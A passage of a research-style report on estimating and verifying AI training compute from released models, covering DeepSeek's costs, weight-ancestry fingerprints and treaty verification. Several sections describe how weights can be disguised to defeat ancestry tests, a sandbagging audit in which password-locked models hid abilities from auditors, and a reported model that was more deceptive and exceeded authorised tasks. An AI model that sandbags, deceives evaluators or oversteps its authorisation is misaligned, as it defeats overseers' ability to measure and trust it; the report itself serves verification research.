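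The estimate is even further off for R1, which scored 71.5%. Under the formula, its 12-point gain over V3 corresponds to 11 times more compute, but DeepSeek reports using about 5% more GPU-hours.

### The reinforcement learning stage

R1's cost gives a rare chance to compare an outside estimate of RL compute with a later disclosure. In early 2025, before DeepSeek had published its settings, Epoch AI estimated the compute for R1-Zero as

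steps × answers per step × tokens per answer × active parameters × 8.

The 8 is the sum of 4 operations for generating each token and 4 for the backward pass. Generation takes 4 because V3's attention requires unusually many operations. Epoch took the number of steps and the length of answers from charts in the first R1 paper. The paper did not state the number of answers per step, so Epoch used the setting from an earlier DeepSeek model and warned that this was the largest source of uncertainty in its estimate.

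| | Epoch's estimate | DeepSeek's later disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Answers per step | 65,536 | 512 |
| Tokens per answer | 4,000 | 4,000 assumed |
| Tokens generated | 2.1 trillion | 21 billion |
| FLOP | about 6 × 10^23 | about 6 × 10^21 |

Epoch's estimate was about 100 times too high if answers averaged 4,000 tokens. DeepSeek capped them at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and at 65,536 after that. If every answer had reached the cap, the same formula would give 6 × 10^22, a tenth of Epoch's figure, though attention would take more compute in such long answers. Epoch's estimate is six times MIRI's post-training ceiling of 10^23, while the disclosed settings put R1-Zero well under that ceiling. The finished weights can't show which estimate is right, because sampling leaves no direct trace in them.

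Epoch's estimate was much closer in dollars, at about $1 million against a reported $294,000, because the chips spent most of their time doing little arithmetic. At 4,000 tokens per answer, R1-Zero's run used under 2% of the chips' 16-bit peak, and Epoch had called even 5% unrealistically low. Waiting for long answers could explain this. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time, enough for 16 steps, so the run had 650 rounds of about 18 minutes each. DeepSeek's public service produced about 50 tokens a second per request, and at that speed an answer of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes. If each round had to wait for its longest answers, most of the chips would have been idle for much of it.

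Erben and colleagues estimated that post-training took about 20% of R1's budget, the figure cited earlier, which is close to Epoch's ratio of RL to pretraining compute. By DeepSeek's own disclosed numbers, it took about 5% of the GPU-hours.

### Four quantities under one name

Most of the public argument compared figures that measure different things. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), written within weeks of the release, repeats that V3 cost $5.6 million and that this was a fiftieth of the cost of comparable models. The V3 figure covers only GPU rental for one successful run, while a company's bill for a comparable model may include salaries, failed runs and hardware. The $294,000 figure for R1 covers only the training done after the base model, V3, was finished. CTV News set it beside a 2023 remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman that training foundation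 models had cost "much more" than $100 million, which makes R1 look more than 340 times cheaper. Including V3 reduces the ratio to about 17, and Altman did not say what his figure covered. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* also notes that the $294,000 comes on top of about $6 million for the base model.

| Quantity | Figure | What the finished model can show | Who supplied the rest |
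|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of the final V3 run | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Active parameters exactly; tokens only as a wide range | DeepSeek |
| Cost of the final runs | $5.87 million | Nothing beyond the compute | DeepSeek; the $2 rent is an assumption |
| Research spending | Unknown | Nothing | Nobody |
| Hardware owned | Unknown; about 50,000 chips by outside estimates | Nothing | Analysts |

The rival claims about hardware don't contradict DeepSeek's. A company with 50,000 comparable chips could supply 2.788 million GPU-hours in 56 hours, so it could easily have used 2,048 of them for a single two-month run. The R1 paper also mentions A100 chips, on which DeepSeek tried out its RL method with a 30-billion-parameter model. The $294,000 doesn't cover that work. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, as saying that the company's problem was never money but export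 bans on chips, which suggests that its whole budget was more than $6 million.

Peer review changes little here. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, DeepSeek let outside scientists examine its models for the *Nature* paper. They could confirm how the models behave, but the GPU-hour count is still DeepSeek's own claim, made more plausible by being ordinary for a model of this design.

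### The distillation allegations

In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, but it did not publish that evidence. Users had already noticed that V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT, though any model could pick this up from ChatGPT replies that people had posted online.

In an appendix to the R1 paper, DeepSeek says that V3's pretraining data consisted of web pages and e-books, and that it didn't deliberately add synthetic data. It also says that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly. DeepSeek's statement covers only pretraining. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives DeepSeek a score of zero for disclosing how it acquires data, and quotes a DeepSeek statement about buying proprietary datasets from other companies. DeepSeek doesn't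 say whether any of that data went into V3, or whether it contained other models' outputs.

DeepSeek disclosed that it used distillation in post-training. It trained V3 on reasoning by an early model of the R1 series, so the $5.576 million figure for V3 leaves out the cost of that teacher model. DeepSeek then trained R1 on about 800,000 supervised examples. About 600,000 were reasoning samples generated with an earlier checkpoint of R1. The other 200,000 covered subjects such as writing and factual questions, and some came from V3's fine-tuning set, whose origin DeepSeek doesn't fully describe. If OpenAI's text entered R1 directly, it most likely did so through these examples.

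But that text can't explain R1's reasoning ability. R1-Zero had no supervised stage at all, and it scored 77.9% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. Its reasoning ability must have come from either V3's base model or the RL. The base model probably didn't learn to reason by copying OpenAI's o1, the reasoning model that R1 matched. DeepSeek gives the base model's knowledge cutoff as July 2024, two months before OpenAI released the first version of o1, and OpenAI never showed customers o1's raw reasoning. R1-Zero also started at 15.6% on AIME and hardly used the word "wait" early in training. The word became common only after step 8,000.

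DeepSeek reported these figures, but an outsider can test several of them. The base model is public, so anyone can measure its score before RL, count its self-checking phrases, and look for knowledge of events after July 2024.

Other groups have also repeated the RL part of the recipe. ByteDance researchers took Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model, and reached about 50% on the same competition with their DAPO algorithm and no supervised stage. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the *Nature* paper, told the journal that such replications suggest DeepSeek did not need OpenAI's outputs. The replications show that the method works, but they don't rule out that DeepSeek used something else as well. Nobody appears to have repeated V3's pretraining and published the GPU-hours, which would be the most direct check on the cost.

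In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that people linked to DeepSeek had evaded OpenAI's access restrictions. The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of collecting Claude's answers through fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, about a fifth of the number of supervised examples used for R1. Both companies relied on their own account records, which outsiders can't inspect. Such records can show that someone collected a model's answers, but not that the answers were used to train V3 or R1, which were both more than a year old by then.

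The weights are unlikely to settle the question either, because they don't show how DeepSeek got its text. That evidence is in OpenAI's customer logs and DeepSeek's data records.

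## Which evidence survives deliberate disguise

The checks on DeepSeek relied on the assumption that the company hadn't altered its models to mislead a verifier. Another developer might change the weights before releasing them, or change how the model answers an inspector. How much a verifier can trust evidence depends on whether such a change would remove it and how much the developer would lose by making the change.

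### Changes that leave every output the same

Reordering a layer's neurons is the best-known way to change a model's weights without changing the function it computes. *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (2023) traces this observation to a 1990 paper by Hecht-Nielsen.

A developer can disguise a model's weights without changing its outputs by rescaling neurons. A ReLU neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It passes on the sum if that is positive and zero if it isn't, and the next layer multiplies this by an output weight. Suppose a neuron has input weights of (3, 4) and an output weight of 2. If a developer doubles the input weights to (6, 8) and halves the output weight to 1, the next layer receives the same numbers.

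| Inputs | Original neuron | Rescaled neuron |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 7 × 2 = 14 | 14 × 1 = 14 |
| (2, −1) | 2 × 2 = 4 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| (1, −1) | 0 × 2 = 0 | 0 × 1 = 0 |

The norm of the input weights has doubled from 5 to 10, but the two models behave identically. A verifier who took large weights as a sign of long training would reach different conclusions about them.

Rescaling works because doubling the input to a ReLU exactly doubles its output. This isn't true of GELU, the smoother function in GPT-2. Llama's feed-forward blocks have two input matrices, and one of them allows the same kind of rescaling.

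An invariant of a transformation is a quantity that the transformation doesn't change. Rescaling a neuron changes the norm of its input weights but not the product of its output and input weights, since 2 × (3, 4) and 1 × (6, 8) both equal (6, 8). The table extends this to a whole feed-forward block, with one matrix that reads the vector passed between layers and another that writes to it. The table's last column covers a rotation, which changes the coordinates of that vector and adjusts every matrix to match.

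| Statistic | Reordering neurons | Rescaling neurons | Rotating the shared vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights compared entry by entry | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Norms of the input matrix's rows | Same values, new order | Changes | Unchanged |
| Singular values of each matrix | Unchanged | Changes | Unchanged |
| Product of the output and input matrices | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changes |
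| Singular values of that product | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Evidence based on the size of weights is easy to change, because weights can be rescaled without harming the model. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, compare how the overall size of the weight matrices varies from layer to layer in two models. Across more than 110 pairs of open models, this method separated independently trained models from members of the same series better than three older methods did. But rescaling changes the sizes it compares, so it is best suited to models that nobody has tried to disguise.

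No list of symmetries is complete. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) separates universal symmetries, which hold for any weights, from accidental ones, which hold only for particular weights. For example, if two neurons happen to have identical input weights, a developer can shift output weight from one to the other without changing their combined output. A quantity that is invariant under the known symmetries may still change under an accidental one.

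### Testing for shared ancestry

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, built a test for whether two models share an ancestor. It uses the product of the output and input matrices, which reordering and rescaling do not change.

Each block of a language model adds its result to the vector it received, so the product of its matrices, M, is a square matrix that maps this vector back to its own coordinates. Training concentrates M on its diagonal. This happens in unrelated models too, so the test removes the shared part:

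R = M − (average of M's diagonal) × identity matrix.

If M has the rows (−3, 1) and (0, −1), its diagonal averages −2. Subtracting that average from each diagonal entry gives R, which has the rows (−1, 1) and (0, 1). Thakur and Khoury call R, scaled to a length of 1, a centred residual signature.

1. Calculate the signature of every block in both models.
2. Compare each block of one model with each block of the other by cosine similarity, and pair the blocks to make the total as high as possible.
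3. Average the similarity over the pairs. Related models should score near 1 and unrelated ones near 0.

The researchers trained eight GPT-2-style models of about 30 million parameters on children's stories, made descendants of each, and reported results for three of them.

| Compared with the original model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Quantised to 8 or 6 bits | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuned with LoRA | 0.998 |
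| Trained for one more pass over the data | 0.980 |
| Pruned by 30% to 70% | 0.937 |
| New model distilled from the original | 0.002 |
| Independently trained model | 0.003 |

The lowest score for any descendant was 0.855, and the highest for any other model was 0.004. Among public models, Llama 2 7B scored 0.995 with its chat version and 0.996 with Vicuna, a fine-tuned descendant. It scored 0.0004 or less with seven models of the same architecture that other developers trained independently.

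Reordering the neurons of fine-tuned models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families changed their scores by less than one part in 10 million, but it reduced ordinary cosine similarity between the weights by more than 93%. In tests on small networks, a measure based on each matrix's singular values had an AUC of 0 after rescaling, meaning it ranked every disguised descendant as less related than every unrelated model.

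The separation is impressive, but the statistical evidence is weaker than it looks because the number of independent models limits the p-value, as in Chen and Du's distillation test. With seven independent models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/8 (0.125), however large the gap. The method also requires models of equal depth and width, and it can't show which of two models came first.

Rotation is a more serious weakness because it changes the signature. Thakur and Khoury argue that the common architectures block this, since their normalisation steps have a separate learned setting for each dimension and a rotation would change the outputs. However, *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) shows that a rotation can preserve the outputs of such models if other weights change to compensate, and that this defeats HuRef, an earlier fingerprint designed to be invariant. A rotation leaves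 the dot products between the rows of the embedding matrix unchanged, so a verifier could still look for a match there.

### Further training, quantisation and pruning

Small changes to a model's behaviour weaken most evidence in the weights without removing ancestry. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, start from the embedding matrices of two models and calculate the rotation that best maps one onto the other. For unrelated models the result should be a random rotation. For related ones it should be close to no rotation at all, or to a simple reordering. They measure closeness by the trace, the sum of the diagonal after undoing the best reordering, and bound the chance of a coincidence by

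p ≤ n! × e^(−trace²/2),

where n is the width and n! is the number of possible reorderings. For a width of 896, the trace has to exceed about 102, out of a maximum of 896, before the result means anything.

In one test, Zhang and Goldstein replaced Qwen2.5-0.5B's entire vocabulary. They discarded its embedding matrix, initialized a new one to zeros and continued pretraining on 12 billion tokens.

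| Tokens of further training | Trace | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.64 billion | 94.5 | Not significant |
| 3.28 billion | 179.6 | 10^-4750 |
| 6.55 billion | 296.1 | 10^-16799 |
| 12.05 billion | 325.9 | 10^-20806 |

The evidence became stronger with more training, presumably because the new rows had to fit the layers that the model had inherited. The p-values assume that unrelated models produce perfectly random rotations, so their exact exponents aren't reliable, but they are far below the significance threshold. Models that started from different random weights showed no sign of shared ancestry, even when they trained on the same data.

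Much longer training weakens the signs. Code Llama, which Meta made by continuing to pretrain Llama 2 on code, scores only 0.336 on the centred signature, though that is still hundreds of times the score of any independent model. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that the order in which a model saw its data also remains detectable after trillions of further tokens. Evidence of a brief late stage is much more fragile. Further training on different text can hide the sparse changes that RL leaves, and it changes the lengths of embedding rows. This training requires compute, but it may also improve the model.

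A developer can quantise a model with little effort. Quantisation rounds every weight, which makes it hard to count how many weights a late training stage left unchanged, but the model's width and ancestry can still be recovered in most tests. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that one older weight-based fingerprint was unstable on a quantised OLMo 2 7B, and that the scores of two such fingerprints fell clearly for some fine-tuned models. The score of the paper's own fingerprint stayed close to 1 for all the fine-tuned models.

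Pruning reduces a model's ability as well as its size. After Thakur and Khoury removed 85% of the weights from small networks, the centred signature scored 0.58, compared with at most 0.20 for unrelated networks. The signature can't compare a model with a parent that had more layers or a greater width. Zhang and Goldstein's method can, and it linked Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and 3B to Llama 3.1 8B, from which Meta had pruned them.

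*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) compared weight-based with output-based methods on 48 modified descendants of six base models. Three weight-based methods identified the correct base model every time. Two output-based methods, which check whether a model still gives a secret answer that its owner planted, succeeded 52% and 58% of the time. A verifier can't use planted answers without the owner's help.

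None of these changes was meant to defeat a particular test. Random noise works poorly for that purpose. When Zhang and Goldstein added noise as large as the weights themselves to Llama 3.2 3B's embedding matrix, the model's score on the multiple-choice exam MMLU fell from 54% to 26%, about what guessing would give, but the trace was still 99% of its maximum. Fine-tuning did little better in *SELF* (2025), which tests a fingerprint based on singular values and eigenvalues. Llama 2 7B became far worse at predicting text before its fingerprint had changed much, and attempts to imitate an unrelated model's fingerprint also failed.

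Thakur and Khoury did much better with a targeted search, which optimised small changes to a 24-layer network to lower its score on their own test while keeping its outputs close to the original. The score reached the level of an unrelated model when the network's loss had risen by only 1.5%, and it fell clearly below that level at 12%. Under the DeepMind scaling law, a 1.5% higher loss would return a language model with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens to the loss it had at about 10 trillion. That would be a large sacrifice in quality if the same percentage applied to a large model, which nobody has tested. The search also targeted only one score, and a developer can't be sure which tests a verifier will run.

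### Retraining on the old model's outputs

A developer can remove weight ancestry entirely by training a new model from random weights on the old one's outputs. In Thakur and Khoury's tests, distilled students showed no more relation to their teachers than unrelated models did. No improvement to the test would change this, because the student inherits no weights.

A student model distilled from a teacher carries traces of its own training. A verifier can count its parameters, estimate how many tokens it was trained on and date its knowledge, but these findings describe the student, not the teacher. The student's outputs also somewhat resemble the teacher's, but this resemblance is as ambiguous as other evidence of distillation.

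Shared mistakes may be part of that resemblance. Li looked at rare facts that two models both got wrong and measured how often they gave the same wrong answer. The share was zero for most pairs from different companies and 56% for GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, which probably use the same weights. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 shared 36% to 50% of its mistakes with models from four different companies. Li suggests that Baidu trained it on a mixture of other models' outputs, so a high share doesn't identify one teacher. Most of Li's comparisons within model families rest on 7 to 71 shared mistakes, and a model that refuses instead of guessing would produce even fewer.

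Retraining takes much more compute than rearranging weights. The startup's student in the earlier example took little compute because it was much smaller than its teacher. A student of the same size trained on as many tokens would double the developer's total compute, before counting the compute used to generate text. The second training run would also give inspectors looking for chips another chance to detect the developer's training.

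### Deliberate underperformance

Developers can also change the answers a verifier relies on. On the scales used earlier, lowering a model's GPQA Diamond score by 12 points cuts the compute estimate to a tenth, and lowering its score on Li's factual test by 16 points cuts the size estimate to a tenth.

Refusals can lower a size estimate without any intent to deceive, as they probably did for Claude Sonnet 4. Li's estimates for Claude Opus also fall, from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for 4.8, and Li treats such figures as lower bounds. On Li's hardest questions, Claude models usually declined when they didn't give the right answer, while GPT-4.1 gave a wrong one 98% of the time. Refusals are easy to count, so a verifier can discount the estimates for models that refuse often, or require an answer, as Qian and colleagues did with GPT-5. But a verifier can't tell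 from a confident wrong answer whether the model lacks the information or is concealing it.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. One team at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic prepared five models. They trained two, Cedar and Oak, to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to identify which models were sandbagging.

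The auditors first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly. They missed Cedar because its trainers had taught it to imitate a weaker model's answers, which made its mistakes look natural. Classifiers reading Cedar's internal activity did detect signs of deception, but the auditors didn't trust these results enough to act on them, partly because similar classifiers gave false alarms on other models.

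In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the auditors could also train the models. For each test, they fine-tuned each model on a single correct worked example from a stronger model. This restored Cedar's full performance and exposed it. The auditors ran out of time to try the method on Oak, but it worked there too when the researchers checked afterwards. The method also raised one honest model's score on GPQA Diamond by 10 points, which led the auditors to accuse that model wrongly. Their final verdicts were right for two of the five models.

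To estimate compute or size, restoring a model's hidden performance matters more than proving that it was hidden. A verifier with the weights could fine-tune the model on a correct example before running each benchmark, but the resulting score may be too high. Oak gained about 35 points on a hacking test, although sandbagging had lowered its score by only 13. Both sandbagging models came from the same base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and the researchers warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than others.

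One of the honest models was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B padded with layers that do nothing. The auditors found it suspicious because it performed worse than its size suggested. Padding would also inflate the estimate from the standard compute formula, so a lower bound on active parameters reliably gives a lower bound on compute only if every layer affects the output. A verifier with the weights can check this by removing layers one at a time.

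With a text-only API, the verifier can look for scores below chance. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows this method from clinical psychology, where examiners use it to detect faked memory loss. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows nothing will get 12 or fewer right about once in 1,000 attempts. A score that low suggests that the respondent knew the answers and avoided them. But when the researchers told small models to underperform, the models mostly favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Llama 3 8B chose options E and F for 58% of its answers when told to do badly. That habit is easy to detect, but a model that has learned to imitate a weaker one, as Cedar did, might not have it.

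### What each disguise does to each kind of evidence

The first column of changes below favours output-based evidence by definition, because those changes leave the outputs the same. Several other entries, including those for embedding rows, are inferred from how a method works and have not been tested directly.

| Evidence | Weights rearranged, same outputs | Further training, quantisation or pruning | New model trained on the old one's outputs | Ability or knowledge withheld |
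|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Exact, unless padded | Exact, though pruning lowers it | Describes the new model only | Unaffected |
| Weight norms and singular values | Unreliable | Change somewhat | Describe the new model only | Little affected |
| Embedding row lengths | Mostly survive; unused rows are free to change | Change somewhat | Describe the new model only | Little affected |
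| Shared ancestry | Survives reordering and rescaling; rotation is harder | Survives, but weaker | Lost | Survives |
| Sparse or low-rank changes since a checkpoint | Hidden until the verifier realigns the weights | Often lost | Lost | Little affected |
| Order of the training data | Survives | Fades slowly | Lost | Untested |
| Width from output probabilities | Survives | Survives fine-tuning and quantisation | Describes the new model only | Survives if the probabilities are honest |
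| Size from factual recall | Survives | Mostly survives | Describes the new model only | Too low |
| Compute from benchmark scores | Survives | Shifts with ability | Too high for the student | Too low |
| Newest events the model knows | Survives | Later, if new text is added | May pass to the new model | Too early |
| Resemblance to a teacher | Survives | Weakens | Present, if the test is sensitive enough | Untested |

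A developer usually loses more by hiding a model's ability than by hiding its training history. Customers who pay for a model want its full performance, and a developer who lowers it for everyone loses the benefit of the training. But a developer can rearrange the weights without any customer noticing, and the unused embedding rows, which help a verifier gauge how often a model saw each token, don't affect its output. The exception is a model that underperforms only for inspectors, as Cedar and Oak did until they saw the password. A verifier can make that harder by testing the same service that customers use, through accounts that the developer can't link to an inspection.

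## Detecting undeclared frontier training from a released model

Suppose a treaty requires developers to declare every training run above a compute threshold, and a company releases a model that seems too capable to have come from any run it declared. To show that the company broke the rule, a verifier has to establish five things.

1. The verifier has the model, or can at least query it.
2. The verifier can estimate the model's training compute.
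3. The estimate exceeds the threshold by more than error could easily explain.
4. No declared run accounts for that compute.
5. A particular party carried out the run.

The argument fails if any one of these is wrong.

### Whether the verifier can get the model

Anyone can download open weights or buy API access. But the developer decides whether to release a model, and a developer who has broken a ban has the most reason to withhold it.

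Finished frontier models can stay private. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and build it into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company dropped the plan after internal tests in which the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went beyond the tasks it was authorised to do. Nothing suggests that OpenAI concealed the training run. But outsiders can't test the model, and they know about it only because OpenAI and the press discussed it.

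Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give more reasons why checking public products isn't enough in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper. A government could use a model privately for disinformation, cyber attacks or research. A dishonest provider might also recognise a verifier's prompts or internet address and change the model's answers, though Baker and colleagues think this may be difficult.

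A released model can carry traces of a private model it was distilled from. Epoch AI, in a post written with Google DeepMind's policy writers, notes that Meta distilled its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. A verifier who tested only one of the smaller models might correctly suspect a large hidden run, but that run would have trained a different model.

### How often an honest developer would look guilty

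Disguising a model mostly makes it look smaller or weaker, which helps violators avoid detection. The risk for honest developers is that an estimate comes out too high.

Epoch AI's benchmark method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average for models whose training compute is known. These errors are multiplicative, so they are easier to handle as base-10 logarithms, where a factor of 2.2 becomes 0.34. If the logarithmic errors follow a bell curve, their average size is about 0.8 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is 0.34 / 0.8 ≈ 0.43, or a factor of about 2.7 in either direction.

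Suppose the verifier accuses a developer only when the estimate is at least three times the threshold. A developer exactly at the threshold, which is still legal, is accused if the estimate is at least 3 times the true value. That is an error of 0.477 in base-10 logarithms, or 0.477 / 0.43 = 1.11 standard deviations, and it happens 13% of the time. A developer at half the threshold is accused if the estimate is at least 6 times the true value, which happens 3.5% of the time. The same calculation gives the chance of accusing developers who did break the rule.

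| True compute, relative to the threshold | Chance of an accusation |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.03% |
| Half | 3.5% |
| Equal | 13% |
| 2 times | 34% |
| 5 times | 70% |
| 10 times | 89% |

Even with a 3.5% error rate, the chance that an accusation is correct depends on how many developers are honest. Suppose the verifier tests 21 models, 20 from honest developers at half the threshold and one from a violator at five times the threshold. The verifier should expect 20 × 3.5% = 0.7 false accusations and 0.7 correct ones, so an accusation is as likely to be wrong as right. Developers also have an incentive to train right up to a fixed limit. If all 20 honest developers did so, the expected number of false accusations would rise to 2.7, and only about one accusation in five would be correct.

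These figures are probably optimistic because they assume that estimates are as likely to be too high as too low. Outdated calibrations overestimate compute because training becomes more efficient over time. If efficiency improves threefold each year, a six-month-old calibration overestimates compute by a factor of 1.7, and the chance of falsely accusing a developer who used half the threshold compute rises from 3.5% to about 10%.

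Large errors may also be more common than a bell curve implies. The rough one-benchmark formula gave DeepSeek-V3 about 55 times the compute that its weights and reported tokens imply. That error is about four standard deviations, which a bell curve would produce in roughly one of every 40,000 models. The comparison is a little unfair because the formula is cruder than Epoch's full method. But V3 was trained unusually efficiently, and a verifier would investigate models that do surprisingly well for their declared compute.

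Monitoring data centres during training can give much lower error rates. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, look for the rhythm in a data centre's power use that comes from many chips working through training steps together. In simulations, their method caught at least 96% of training runs that an operator had declared as inference (the ordinary running of finished models), with a 1% false-alarm rate. A verifier using the benchmark estimate would have to set its cutoff for accusations at ten times the threshold to keep false alarms at 1% for developers exactly at the threshold. With that cutoff, it would catch 96% of violators only if they were about 57 times over the threshold.

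Evading the power method also takes a lot of extra compute. Of eight ways to hide a run, only extreme variation in the work done per step succeeded. The strongest version hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day Kimpson and colleagues still caught at least 87% of such runs, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small training experiments, an operator hiding a run this way needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same loss. A power meter can detect that training is taking place but not whether the run exceeds a threshold, and someone first has to find the site and install the meter.

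### What a second estimate adds

A verifier can reduce the error by averaging two estimates, provided that their errors are independent. Averaging the logarithms of two equally good, independent estimates cuts the standard deviation from 0.43 to 0.43 / √2 ≈ 0.30. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation is

0.43 × √((1 + ρ) / 2).

With a correlation of 0.8, this is 0.41, barely an improvement. The table's last column uses the earlier example of 20 honest developers at half the threshold and one violator at five times the threshold.

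| Evidence | Accuses at the threshold | Accuses at half | Accuses at 5 times | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 13% | 3.5% | 70% | 50% |
| Two, independent | 6% | 0.5% | 77% | 88% |
| Two, correlation of 0.8 | 12% | 2.8% | 71% | 56% |

Two estimates that share a calibration set are likely to be strongly correlated. Suppose two agencies each fit curves to Meta's Llama 3 models but use different benchmarks. If a developer needs half as much compute as Meta did to reach the same ability, both agencies will overestimate its compute by about 2x, and their agreement will look like confirmation. More benchmarks wouldn't help much. With a correlation of 0.8, the average of a hundred estimates would still be above the threshold for about 2% of developers whose true compute was half the threshold.

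Estimating size from factual recall and compute from benchmarks is somewhat better, because the two methods measure different abilities. But both rely largely on data from open-weight models, and both estimates could be too high for a model trained for unusually long on good data.

The most independent evidence comes from outside the model, such as records of chip purchases or the power use of a suspected site. Errors in counting chips don't depend on how efficiently a developer trains. If the chips available to a company over the relevant months could have supplied only a tenth of the compute estimated from benchmarks, that estimate is probably wrong.

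### Whether a declared run explains the model

A verifier needs a reliable list of declared training runs to identify an undeclared one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime with compute thresholds has its own technical means of confirming that reported compute is accurate or that developers have disclosed every relevant run.

Even with a perfect list, a model may look too large for innocent reasons. In the earlier distillation example, the startup's student model took less pretraining compute than the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. If it matched its teacher on benchmarks, the capability method would estimate its compute at 12 times that limit, and the startup would be accused over compute that the teacher's owner had used.

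A company may also have fine-tuned a model that someone else declared, or one that predates the treaty. If an ancestry test such as Thakur and Khoury's matches the suspect model to a declared one, the verifier can attribute most of the suspect model's compute to the declared run, which can clear the developer. This test is much more reliable than the compute estimate that raised the suspicion, but it requires access to the weights and a candidate parent model.

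A dishonest developer could declare one large training run and use that declaration to cover a second model of similar size. Kuditipudi and colleagues' test for the order of training data would help if the treaty required developers to deposit that order with each declaration, because the second model should show no trace of the first run's order. If the developer trained both models on the same data in the same order to get around this, the ancestry test would still show that they were separate models, provided they started from different random weights.

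### Who trained it, when and where

For an open-weight model, a verifier can at best say that training ended between the latest event the model's answers reliably reflect and the model's release. Suppose a treaty takes effect in January 2027, and in June 2027 a company releases a model whose answers reflect no events after September 2026. The company may have finished training legally in autumn 2026, or it may have trained through spring 2027 on older text. The verifier would need company records or evidence from the data centre to tell which happened.

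The weights contain no record of where the model was trained, but an international inspector needs a site to visit and a government to hold responsible. The organisation that publishes a model may not have trained it, and anyone can upload a file under an invented name. Ancestry tests can link the file to a known model but not to a training site.

Identifying the company doesn't settle who is to blame. A cloud provider may not have known what its customer was doing, and a government may or may not have supported the run. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers and host governments to report violations, because they should usually notice them before an international body does. A provider or government that fails to report a violation could then share the blame, but only after someone has located the run.

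### What the main proposals rely on

Published plans for verifying AI agreements mostly look for chips, data centres and people.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods. Governments could use five without permission: satellite and infrared images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three are inspections, which require access to data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The other two require special hardware that tracks a chip's location or reports forbidden uses. None involves analysing a finished model. The closest is inspecting developers, which would mean reading documents and training records and perhaps reviewing code.

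In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) focus on tracking chips because they expect secret data centres to be easy to hide. Inspectors would then check that known chips aren't being used in a large training run. One method is to split the chips into small groups, for example of 128, with connections between groups that are fast enough to serve text to customers but too slow for efficient joint training. The proposal also covers countries evaluating each other's finished models, where the main aim is to ensure that the model being tested is the one in use.

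Another method is compute accounting, described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). A company tries to prove that no forbidden run took place by showing that none of its recorded work contributed to one, and that the recorded work adds up to the full capacity of its chips. An inspector can re-run a sample of the work to check the records.

Compute accounting has a margin of error too. A company with 10,000 H800 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If its records cover 95% of them, 1.08 million are unaccounted for. At the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3, those hours are enough for about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above MIRI's limit but well below the European threshold.

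Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: security features built into chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors that measure properties such as power, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They break verification into parts, including checking declared work and finding undeclared data centres, and note that a regime is only as strong as its weakest part. Developers would declare their training data and code along with their weights, so inspectors would test models together with those records.

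The table lists how each proposal would use a finished model.

| Proposal | Main evidence | Role of a finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Sites, shipments, money, insiders, chips | None |
| Scher and Thiergart | Chip locations and records of their use | Evaluated with its owner's cooperation |
| Baker and colleagues | Chips, sensors, staff, intelligence | Declared and tested with its training records |

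Baker and colleagues include open-source information, such as news reports and social media posts, among their supplementary methods. This information might reveal a forbidden model through the model's economic, scientific or military effects. They warn that these effects may not be visible until the model has caused harm or given its owner an unfair advantage.

### The case for examining released models

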